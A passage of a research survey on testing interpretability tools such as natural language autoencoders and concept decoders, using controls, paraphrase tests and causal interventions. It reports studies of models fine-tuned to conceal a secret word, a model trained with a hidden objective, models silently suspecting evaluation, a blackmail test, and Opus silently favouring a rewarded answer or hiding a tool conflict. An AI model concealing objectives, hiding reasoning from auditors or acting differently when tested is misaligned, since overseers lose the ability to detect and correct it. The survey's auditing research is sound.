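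Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, the dictionary's directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Across several such restrictions, the SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones: they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. A similar control for a PCD would freeze the encoder at its random starting weights and train only the decoder. If the decoder still answered questions about users nearly as well, its success would not be evidence that training had found special directions.

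The standard control for probes uses random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

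| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words. The decoders in explainer pairs are vastly larger than this probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a pretrained language model used as the probe learned random tags with 74% accuracy, about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. But other tests in the same paper suggested that this probe relied less on its own learning than the other probes did, so selectivity is hard to interpret when the probe is a language model.

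A more specific control randomises the labels while keeping the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position keeps that shortcut but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control. For an explainer, the suspected shortcut is the text, so the equivalent control needs activations from the same text with different correct answers.

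### Models that conceal a word

Fine-tuned copies of a model can provide such activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, September 2026) used twelve such copies, three from each of four base models. Each copy was fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever stating it. The researchers explained the copies' activations with the NLAs released for the base models. These NLAs had never been trained on any of the copies.

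All three copies of a base model read the same user messages, none of which contained a secret word. The explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, depending on the base model, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies, neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, so it must have come from the activations.

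The explanations were less accurate about the word's role. For one token of the question "What is the secret word in this text?", they described educational quizzes about the moon, word associations for "ship", or vocabulary about snow and ice. The text contained no such quiz, and these explanations didn't mention that the model was hiding anything. An auditor would get a useful clue along with a false account of the text.

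In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, removed much of the text's contribution before the verbalizer received anything. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt and subtracted one activation from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes whatever both models represent identically. When the verbalizer described this difference, it recovered the secret word for most of the models, even though it had been trained only on whole activations. Training it further on such differences improved recovery for models it had not been trained on.

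The researchers also checked that verbalizers can handle this kind of arithmetic. They combined activations as in "king − man + woman" and counted how often the explanation named the expected word, here "queen". At the best position, it did 80% to 87% of the time, and it almost never named the subtracted word. When the activation for the third word (here "woman") never produced the expected word on its own, the combination still did 77% to 82% of the time.

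These results are the clearest evidence that NLAs can convey information that the text doesn't contain. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles similarly recovered facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added to a model. But secret-word models may be unusually easy cases. Jakkli and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may act like a large constant vector added to the activations, similar to their pirate vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the most informative positions come before the user's prompt, which fits this explanation because the model has not yet received a question to which the word is relevant. They also rescale every difference to a standard length, so the verbalizer receives small differences at the same strength as large ones. It can therefore easily describe an effect of fine-tuning that has little influence on what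 the model does.

### The audit of a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in a more realistic setting. They gave an automated auditor a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The auditor found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often with an NLA's explanations than without them. It could do so without access to the data that had instilled the objective, and the NLA had not been trained on those data either.

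But both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model they explain, as Denamganaï notes. Here that model already had the hidden objective, so the verbalizer inherited it through its weights, even though the verbalizer's own training data never mentioned it. The verbalizer might have written about the objective because the activation contained it or because it had inherited it. In the secret-word experiments, by contrast, the verbalizers came from the base models and had never learned the words.

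The audit shows that the explanations helped the auditor. To find out where the help came from, researchers could run the same text through a version of the model without the objective and give the resulting activations to the same verbalizer. If the explanations still pointed to the objective, the verbalizer's weights would be supplying it. Researchers could also explain the misaligned model with an NLA built from the clean version. If that NLA failed to reveal the objective, the result would be harder to interpret, because the NLA might be worse at describing the altered activations. A verbalizer copied from the misaligned model could also hide the objective, if it had inherited a learned tendency to conceal it.

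### A test for Predictive Concept Decoders

Li and colleagues suggest testing explainers on cases where two models respond differently to the same input. For a PCD, the test could use two copies of Llama that differ in one belief. Suppose both copies train on biographies of an invented surgeon, Robin Vale. The biographies are identical except that copy A's describe Vale as a man and copy B's describe Vale as a woman. Both copies then read this message: "Robin Vale is speaking at our school next week. What should I ask?"

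A single PCD, trained only on the original Llama, explains both copies. Its encoder reads the activations over the message, and its decoder must say whether the model takes Vale to be a man or a woman. Fine-tuning should be light so that the PCD still works on the copies. When Li and colleagues used a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six sets of questions. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs mostly work well on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models.

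One invented person is not enough, because the training might make copy A lean towards men in general. The experiment should therefore use, say, 100 people, with 50 men and 50 women in copy A and the genders reversed in copy B. The main result would be

D = average of [p("man" | copy taught "man") − p("man" | copy taught "woman")]

where *p* is the decoder's probability for the answer "man", and the average runs over the 100 people. A decoder that uses only the text and its own assumptions gives the same probability for both copies, so D is zero. This holds even if it strongly favours men. If the probability of "man" is 0.97 for one copy and 0.61 for the other, the decoder answers "man" both times and is right only half the time, but D is 0.36, so the message has conveyed something about the belief.

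The experimenters would first confirm that each copy uses the right pronouns for these people in other conversations. They would also train two probes on some of the people and test them on the rest. One would predict the belief from the layer-15 activations, and the other from the PCD's active concepts and their scores.

| Probe on activations | Probe on concepts | D | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
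| Fails | Fails | Zero | The belief is probably not available at this layer over this message, so the test says little about the PCD |
| Succeeds | Fails | Zero | The encoder probably drops the belief |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Zero | The message contains the belief, but the decoder ignores it and relies on the text or its own assumptions |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Positive | The decoder gets information about the subject model that neither the text nor its own knowledge could supply |
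| Succeeds | Succeeds | Negative | The message contains the belief, but the decoder misinterprets it |

If D is positive, people could try to tell from the labels alone which copy produced each list of concepts. If they did no better than chance while the decoder succeeded, the pair would be using a code that its labels don't explain. It would be a good sign if one copy's list contained "Luis" and the other's contained "she", even though neither label mentions Robin Vale.

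A positive D would still not show that Llama uses what the decoder detected, because the biographies might leave a trace that does not affect which pronouns Llama chooses. That trace might also be stronger than the one left by a belief Llama forms during a conversation. The experimenters could vary the number of biographies to measure how faint a belief the PCD can detect. If D fell to zero while the copies still used the right pronouns, the PCD would be missing beliefs strong enough to affect what Llama writes.

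## Whether readers outside the trained pair can use the messages

The secret-word experiments show that an NLA's text can carry information that was in the activation but not in the prompt. An auditor still has to interpret that text correctly and, unlike the reconstructor, has not been trained on how the verbalizer uses words. Researchers have studied this problem by rewording explanations to see whether the reconstructor can still reconstruct the activation, and by giving explanations to readers that never trained with the verbalizer.

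### Rewording the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If the verbalizer encoded information in its choice of synonyms or the order of its snippets, a rewrite that kept the obvious meaning would destroy that information, and the FVE would fall sharply. But paraphrasing the text, translating it into French and shuffling its bullet points each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training.

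Two other rewrites hurt reconstruction much more. One removed claims that contradicted each other, and the other compressed the explanation to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both rewrites discard information, and they don't count it as clear evidence of a code. The first result is still a problem for human readers, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, yet the reconstructor apparently did better with both. An explanation that mentions a cookbook and then a diet clinic might place the activation somewhere between the two, which helps the reconstructor but leaves a person unsure which to believe.

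Denamganaï ran a finer version of the test on 60 conversations, after registering the prediction that an outside model's rewording would do serious damage. Damage is measured as the angle by which the reconstruction moves, divided by the angle to the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation. A score of 0 means no damage, and 1 means as much damage as substituting the other conversation's explanation. The median paraphrase scored only 0.021, while shuffling the words scored 0.152. Denamganaï concludes that whatever convention the pair shares lies in word order rather than word choice. But ordinary English also depends on word order, so some of the damage from shuffling may not involve a convention.

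Authorship still had a small effect. Outside paraphrases did more damage than substitutions from the verbalizer's own list of likely words, even when both changed the same amount of text (a difference of 0.073, p = 0.041). About 5% of the paraphrases scored above 0.25, although a judge had found their meaning unchanged. A reader could not tell from the text which explanations would break in this way.

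Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor read explanations by another model's verbalizer. The switch removed roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement in reconstruction from reinforcement learning. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt, which any competent reader can follow.

The warm start probably does much to keep the text readable. Without it, the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense at first, and some early runs ended in garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it likely that enough further training would produce an unreadable code even after a warm start. They have not seen this happen, but they have seen the quality of the writing decline steadily.

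### How much of the text is true

A readable explanation can still be false. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge them. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. According to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The false claims are usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

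Claims that reappear in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and repetition rather than trusting single details. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets doesn't reliably show whether the claim is true, because the results are too noisy on individual transcripts.

Zhang and Turner gave an NLA a false warm start by asking Claude to work out what a language model would attend to in each passage, and then to write related nonsense instead. One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textiles, and Claude wrote that the craft had begun in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Zhang and Turner used Qwen2.5-7B as the subject model and did the rest of the training in the usual way. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the NLA's explanations of 1,000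 new passages.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the reconstruction gap but barely improved the truthfulness of the falsely started NLA. It also made the ordinary NLA less truthful, whereas the rate of false claims in Anthropic's models stayed flat. The difference may come from the size of the subject model, the small training set or the judge. Better reconstruction doesn't explain the difference, because the Opus 4.6 NLA has a lower FVE (0.61) and far more plausible claims.

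Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for how text that is nearly always false can allow such good reconstruction. One is that a few true words provide most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when Claude was making things up, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the falsehoods vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns. If passages about textiles tend to yield claims about Portugal, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portugal" as a sign of textiles, but the word would mislead other readers.

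If a few words carry the message, a reader who knows which ones can ignore the rest, but if the falsehoods carry it, the pair is using fluent English as a private code. The FVE of 0.67 favours the first explanation, but Zhang and Turner did not test the two directly. Changing one false claim at a time, as Dingeto did, would distinguish them.

### One true account among fluent rivals

An explanation with many false claims could still be useful if its true claims are the ones an auditor needs. Denamganaï therefore measured what readers can do with the explanations. The study used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and real conversations between users and chatbots (96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma).

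A language model read each conversation's transcript and wrote a short, true account of one aspect: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did, or what the assistant did. The same model then wrote up to eight altered versions of the account, changing one or two claims in each. In one conversation, the user is writing a "reality-shifting" adventure, and "reality-shifting" becomes "time-traveling" in an altered version. The reader sees an explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation and has to pick the true account from among these versions.

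Much of the work went into making sure that the rival accounts were false. Any words a rival introduced had to be absent from the transcript, and a judge with access to the transcript had to choose the true account over the rival in both orders. Both orders were needed because the judge was strongly biased towards the first account. Given two true accounts, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

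A reader's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. If the true account beats six of eight rivals, the score is 0.75, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. But a reader may do better than guessing without any evidence, because an edited sentence often sounds slightly less natural than the original. Denamganaï therefore repeats every test with an explanation from a different conversation. The resulting score is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain is

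gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read the Qwen explanations scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563. Its gain is 0.052 / 0.437, or about 12% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. More than half of the difference between 0.5 and 0.615 came from the line-up itself, so measuring from 0.5 instead of the floor would overstate the effect of the explanations.

The table gives the gains for Qwen. In an easier test, the wrong options are true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only has to recognise which conversation the explanation is about. In the last column, Denamganaï paraphrased the true account but not the wrong options, so that matching its original wording would not help. An asterisk marks gains that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

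| Reader | Evidence | Other conversations | Edited rivals | Edited rivals, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | Explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor | Explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0%* |
| Linear probe | Activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9%* |
| Small entailment model | Transcript | 55.9% | 62.9% | Not run |
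| Small entailment model | Explanation | 2.6%* | 7.4%* | 2.6%* |

The language model could usually tell which conversation an explanation described but rarely which account of that conversation was true. It did better with Gemma's explanations, gaining about 25% with either wording, only a quarter of what it gained from the transcript. This is consistent with the training objective, which doesn't require an explanation to rule out a similar but false account. Denamganaï cites a comparable result from Chalnev's version of the method, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

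The language model's judgements did depend on the explanations, since its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added an invented word, "zorblax", to both the true account and the explanation. The model came from a different family than the one that wrote the accounts, so its results don't reflect a bias towards its own family's writing, and a judge from the family that wrote them did no better. The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly due to the test's design, because a judge reading the same transcript had already removed any rival it might accept. But even the small entailment model, which only estimates whether one text implies another, gained 63% from the transcript.

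The verbalizer probably doesn't cause the whole shortfall, because the linear probe, which reads the activation directly, did no better against the rivals. The probe predicts a numerical summary of the transcript. The exact summary would have given a gain of 81%, so most of the loss comes from trying to recover it from a single activation. The missing details may be stored at other tokens, or in a form that a general-purpose probe misses.

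The test may also underestimate what an auditor could learn in practice. Each reader got one explanation of one activation, but Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across many tokens. On the other hand, an explanation from the wrong conversation may mislead a reader, which would lower the baseline score and exaggerate the gain.

Other ways of turning Gemma's activation into text did no better. The language model gained 19% from the answers of an activation oracle prompted to "Describe this text" without seeing the accounts, and 7% from a list of the tokens that the activation most directly predicts. The oracle's answers and the NLA's explanations of the same activations also had little in common. Of the concepts in the oracle's answers, 71% had no support in the NLA's explanations, and 84% of the NLA's concepts had no support in the oracle's answers. The two could both be right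 about different things, but someone who read only one would get a very incomplete description.

### Giving the explanations to another reconstructor

If an NLA's two halves share a private code, its own reconstructor should extract more information from the explanations than one from outside the pair would. Denamganaï tested this by giving Qwen's explanations to Gemma's reconstructor and Gemma's to Qwen's. Each reconstructor turns the explanation and every candidate account into vectors, then picks the account whose vector is closest in direction to the explanation's. The same reconstructor produces all the vectors being compared, so it doesn't matter that Qwen and Gemma have different activation spaces.

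The table shows how many percentage points more the NLA's own reconstructor gained than the stranger did, with 95% intervals.

| Explanations from | True account as first written | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's NLA | −0.3 (−7.4 to 6.8) | −5.3 (−18.3 to 8.4) |
| Gemma's NLA | +12.2 (4.5 to 19.9) | −18.0 (−31.9 to −4.8) |

For Qwen, the trained partner had no advantage over an outside reader. For Gemma, the partner did clearly better with the original wording, which Denamganaï takes as evidence that the Gemma pair shares conventions that an outsider misses. With the paraphrased accounts, the outsider did better because Gemma's own reconstructor fell below its floor, and Denamganaï has no explanation for this.

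A simpler account of the first column is that Gemma's reconstructor, which comes from a larger model, performs better with any explanation. Suppose that training with the verbalizer gives the reconstructor the same advantage, *c*, in both pairs, and that Gemma's reconstructor is better in general by *r*. The partner's lead is then c − r = −0.3 with Qwen's explanations and c + r = 12.2 with Gemma's, so *c* and *r* are both about 6. On this account, both pairs have a modest advantage from training together, and the apparent difference between them comes from the quality of the reconstructors. The calculation is rough because the two sets of conversations differ slightly and the intervals are wide. For the paraphrased column it gives a negative *c*, so any advantage depends on the wording of the explanations.

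The foreign reconstructor may also be less independent of the trained pair than it seems. Both NLAs come from the same developers and presumably had similar warm starts on Claude's summaries, so they could share conventions that neither would share with a person. But private conventions cannot be the main reason readers fail against the edited rivals, because the partner, which has learned all of them, fails too.

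### Whether a hint caused the answer

An auditor could answer all the line-up questions from a transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore used the multiple-choice questions with hints to test claims about the model's own processing. Qwen and Gemma answered each question with and without a hint, giving a single letter and no written reasoning. Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint. If it answers D when a note says that a Stanford professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. In a control prompt, the professor favours B and Qwen still answers B. In both transcripts Qwen gives the letter named in the hint, so only the run without a hint shows which answer the hint caused. Other hints included answer metadata, a supposedly hidden grading function and information from unauthorised access.

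The reader has to decide whether the hint drove the answer or the model relied on its own knowledge. A reader who knows the correct answers can do well without any information about the model, because hints that change an answer always point to a wrong option in this design, while control hints often point to the right one. This shortcut scores 0.82 on one of the two question sets. Denamganaï therefore also scored subsets in which every hint is wrong, where the shortcut does no better than chance.

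No reader of the explanations or the activation gained more than 8% on any of these sets, for either subject model. The explanations at the chosen position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due, but never the hint. A linear probe trained on labelled examples did much better on the same activations, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on the two question sets and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma.

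In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood similarly concluded that an NLA can put the influence of a user's opinion into words but does not report whether the opinion changed the answer. Denamganaï's explanations at an earlier position, the last token of the hint, fit this description. They echoed the hint's content equally whether or not the hint went on to change the answer.

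Denamganaï chose the position where the probe did best out of nine, which inflates its score on Qwen. The probe may also be detecting something simpler than the influence of a hint. A hint that changes the answer conflicts with what the model would have said, while a control hint agrees with it, so the model is probably less sure of its answer in the first case. If the probe detects this uncertainty, the activation may contain no representation of "the hint caused this" for the verbalizer to report. Mentioning the uncertainty would still have helped the readers, but their low gains suggest that the explanations rarely did so.

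Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used explanations to check whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if a grading model found a clear reference to a test in any of them. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a suspicion in writing. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every case.

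Here the outside reader needs only a theme, which is what the explanations convey best. But both comparisons change the text, and a verbalizer that only recognised the style of a benchmark question would produce the same pattern without reporting any suspicion by the model that it was being tested. The explanations can also miss this suspicion when the model states it openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote down this suspicion more often than the explanations indicated it, and even explanations of tokens next to such a remark did not mention it.

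### Mild codes and strong ones

These tests suggest that released NLAs have at most weak private codes, whereas Dingeto found strong ones in every standard sandbox run. Part of the difference comes from what the tests can detect. If an explanation falsely says "market", as in the sandbox, the false claim survives translation into French, careful paraphrasing and reshuffling of the sentences. Most of the rewording tests would therefore miss a code built from false content. Removing contradictory claims is the rewrite most likely to disturb such a code, and it did lower the FVE substantially.

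Replacing the reconstructor did reveal private codes in the sandbox. Denamganaï's replacement had little effect, but it measured success against edited rivals, where even the reconstructor trained with the explainer gained under 20% with Qwen's explanations. A code that mainly helps to rebuild the activation might barely affect this score. Anurin's exchange of reconstructors measured the reconstruction itself and found a larger loss, although some of that loss could come from differences between the models rather than from private meanings.

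The warm starts also differ. Dingeto's, like Zhang and Turner's false one, taught the verbalizer to assert things that the activation could not support. The released NLAs were warm-started on Claude's ordinary summaries, which are mostly true of the text, so the verbalizer can get a good part of its reward from accurate descriptions. But the summaries also contain names and quotations that a single activation may not hold, and a verbalizer that learns to imitate them will learn to produce unsupported details of this kind. Even if no code has formed, this could explain why released NLAs are fairly reliable about themes but so unreliable about specifics.

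### The same test for a list of concepts

Denamganaï tested NLAs, an activation oracle and a list of likely tokens, but not a PCD. A PCD's decoder gets vectors while a person gets labels, so a version of the test for PCDs would need two replacements, one to test the vectors and one to test the labels.

To test the vectors, researchers could train two PCDs on the same Llama model from different random starting points, then feed the first encoder's vectors to the second decoder. This would require no further training, because both decoders accept vectors of the same size in the same place. If the second decoder answered questions about users nearly as well as the first, any network that had learned to interpret Llama's layer 15 could use the vectors. If it failed, each pair would have its own code. Training a new decoder on the first encoder's vectors would be less informative, since a network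 with eight billion parameters could probably learn even an arbitrary code. How quickly it learned might still be informative, as it was for the new listeners in Chaabouni's experiments.

A test of the labels would replace the decoder with an ordinary language model. The model would receive the written descriptions of the active concepts, with their scores, and would try to pick the true account of the user or the model being explained from a set of edited alternatives. The original decoder would take the same test. Both would then repeat it with concepts from another conversation to set a baseline for each.

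Suppose the decoder's gain is 60% and the label reader's is 10%. The message then contains information missing from the labels, either because the labels are poor or because the decoder has learned to interpret combinations of concepts that make no sense individually. Showing the reader the passages on which each concept is most active would help to distinguish these explanations. If the reader's gain rose to 50%, better labels would solve most of the problem. If it stayed at 10%, the meaning would probably lie in the combinations, and a person checking a list that includes "Luis" and "Jeff" would be unlikely to work out how the decoder interprets it.

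Huang and colleagues ran something close to half of this test when they had GPT-5-mini check whether the PCD's concept descriptions were relevant to a concept they had injected. But they gave GPT-5-mini the injected concept, and checking descriptions against a known concept is much easier than inferring the concept from the descriptions. Their paper does not report a comparison in which the decoder and an outside reader answer the same questions from the same concepts.

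## Interventions on the explained model

If a reader can recover a fact from an explanation, the activation contained that fact and the explanation conveyed it. To find out whether the subject model uses the fact, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe how its behavior changes.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation can therefore contain results left over from finished computations, and a probe, a PCD or an NLA may pick these up as easily as anything else in the activation.

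Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how much such information matters by removing it. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in the last-layer activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. If *w* is the probe's direction, replacing an activation *h* with

h − (w · h) w / ‖w‖²

leaves that probe nothing to find. They then trained a new probe on the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. BERT had to predict words from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

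| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

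BERT clearly relies on parts of speech. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, a probe's accuracy on a property was almost unrelated to the damage from removing that property (a rank correlation of 0.09). The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 random directions also ruins the predictions.

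In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3, so BERT may make slight use of the information in that setting. Removing the information at the last layer also doesn't rule out that earlier layers use it, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT no longer uses phrase boundaries by the last layer.

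Dictionary entries can mislead in the same way. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". An SAE had entries that responded strongly to individual names. Removing one entry lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits (raw scores that are converted into probabilities), from an average of 3.7. Even with fifteen such entries removed together, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of prompts. The most selective entries tended to have the weakest effects (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the entries' effects shrank considerably, even where the entries still responded as before.

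If removing information from the network has no effect, that doesn't prove the information is irrelevant, because the network may hold a second copy. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this point about failed tests of necessity in general.

### Swapping one quantity between two inputs

Removing something can show that it matters, but not that it plays the role of a particular model variable. The strictest test of that role is the interchange intervention, which generalises the carry swaps in addition networks. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input. They take the part of the source run's activation that should hold the variable, copy it into the base run, and let the network finish. Then they make the same swap in the account they are testing, which is written as a small causal model. The account is a causal abstraction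 of the network if the two match under all such swaps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formal definitions.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed account is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 5 + 1 + 2. In the source, S is 6, so after the swap the network should output 6 + 3 = 9. A different network might add the last two numbers first. The same location would hold 1 + 2 = 3 in the source run, and the swap would produce 1 + 3 = 4. Both networks get every ordinary sum right, so only the swap distinguishes them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a network with perfect ordinary accuracy sometimes departs from the account after a swap. Real networks rarely match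 an account on every pair of inputs, so researchers report the share of pairs on which they do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this share, the interchange intervention accuracy, as a measure of how well the account approximates the network.

Researchers still have to decide which part of the activation corresponds to the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that this mapping can be so entangled that it offers little insight into the network. A very flexible mapping could do much of the computation itself. This is less of a risk with a PCD concept because its row in the encoder is a single fixed direction. An English sentence has no location in the network, but an NLA's reconstructor gives it one by turning it into a vector.

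### Editing an NLA's explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor in this way on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that the model plans this rhyme before it starts the line. The NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". If *z* is the original explanation, *z′* the edited one and R the reconstructor, the edit corresponds to the direction

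Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They added this direction to the model's activation *h* at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the length of the push relative to the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged the steering successful about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

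Another method, direct patching, replaces the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. It did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning.

Patching applies the edit at its natural size, which may partly explain the difference. If the two reconstructions had a cosine of 0.98, Δ would be only a fifth as long as the activation, whereas "rabbit" disappeared at half the activation's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread across several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly. In the first two cases, the explanation could be right about the plan even though Opus barely depends on it at that layer and token.

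The successful edits are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the explanation. The vector Δ comes from two texts, and an experimenter could write both without looking at the model. A good control would use invented sentences such as "The next line ends with a rabbit" and "The next line ends with a mouse", which might give a similar vector that steers just as well. If they did, the verbalizer's account of the activation would have contributed nothing to the result. The experiment would still show that the reconstructor turns "mouse" into a direction that also functions as a mouse direction in Opus, which is evidence against a private meaning for that word. It does not show that the rest of the explanation is accurate, because subtraction cancels most of what the two texts share. The explanation of the couplet also included a "Foolish poetry!" header and somebody painting in a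 white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

### From reward to penalty

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Their other experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took five explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did when a random vector was added, and every answer was still a number.

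The edit didn't mention a different answer, so its effect is harder to explain as making a particular word more likely. But Opus always gives an odd number when the formula is absent, so the vector might have weakened the trace of a reward without making Opus treat even numbers as penalised. Letting the user ask for any number would be an easy way to separate these possibilities. Weakening the reward should return the share of even numbers to its usual level, while a penalty should push it below that level.

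Šekrst and Geld add that even a clear result would not show what kind of state the edit changed, because a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions and a disposition towards certain outputs could all respond in the same way. The original behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

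Neither edit tests a claim about how the model reached an answer. One of their case studies comes closer. A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and reused it. The researchers compared this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. This evidence is about the model's processing and does not depend on the NLA. It is only an estimate, though, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends using such estimates to choose which connections to test by intervention.

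### Changing the model and reading the explanation

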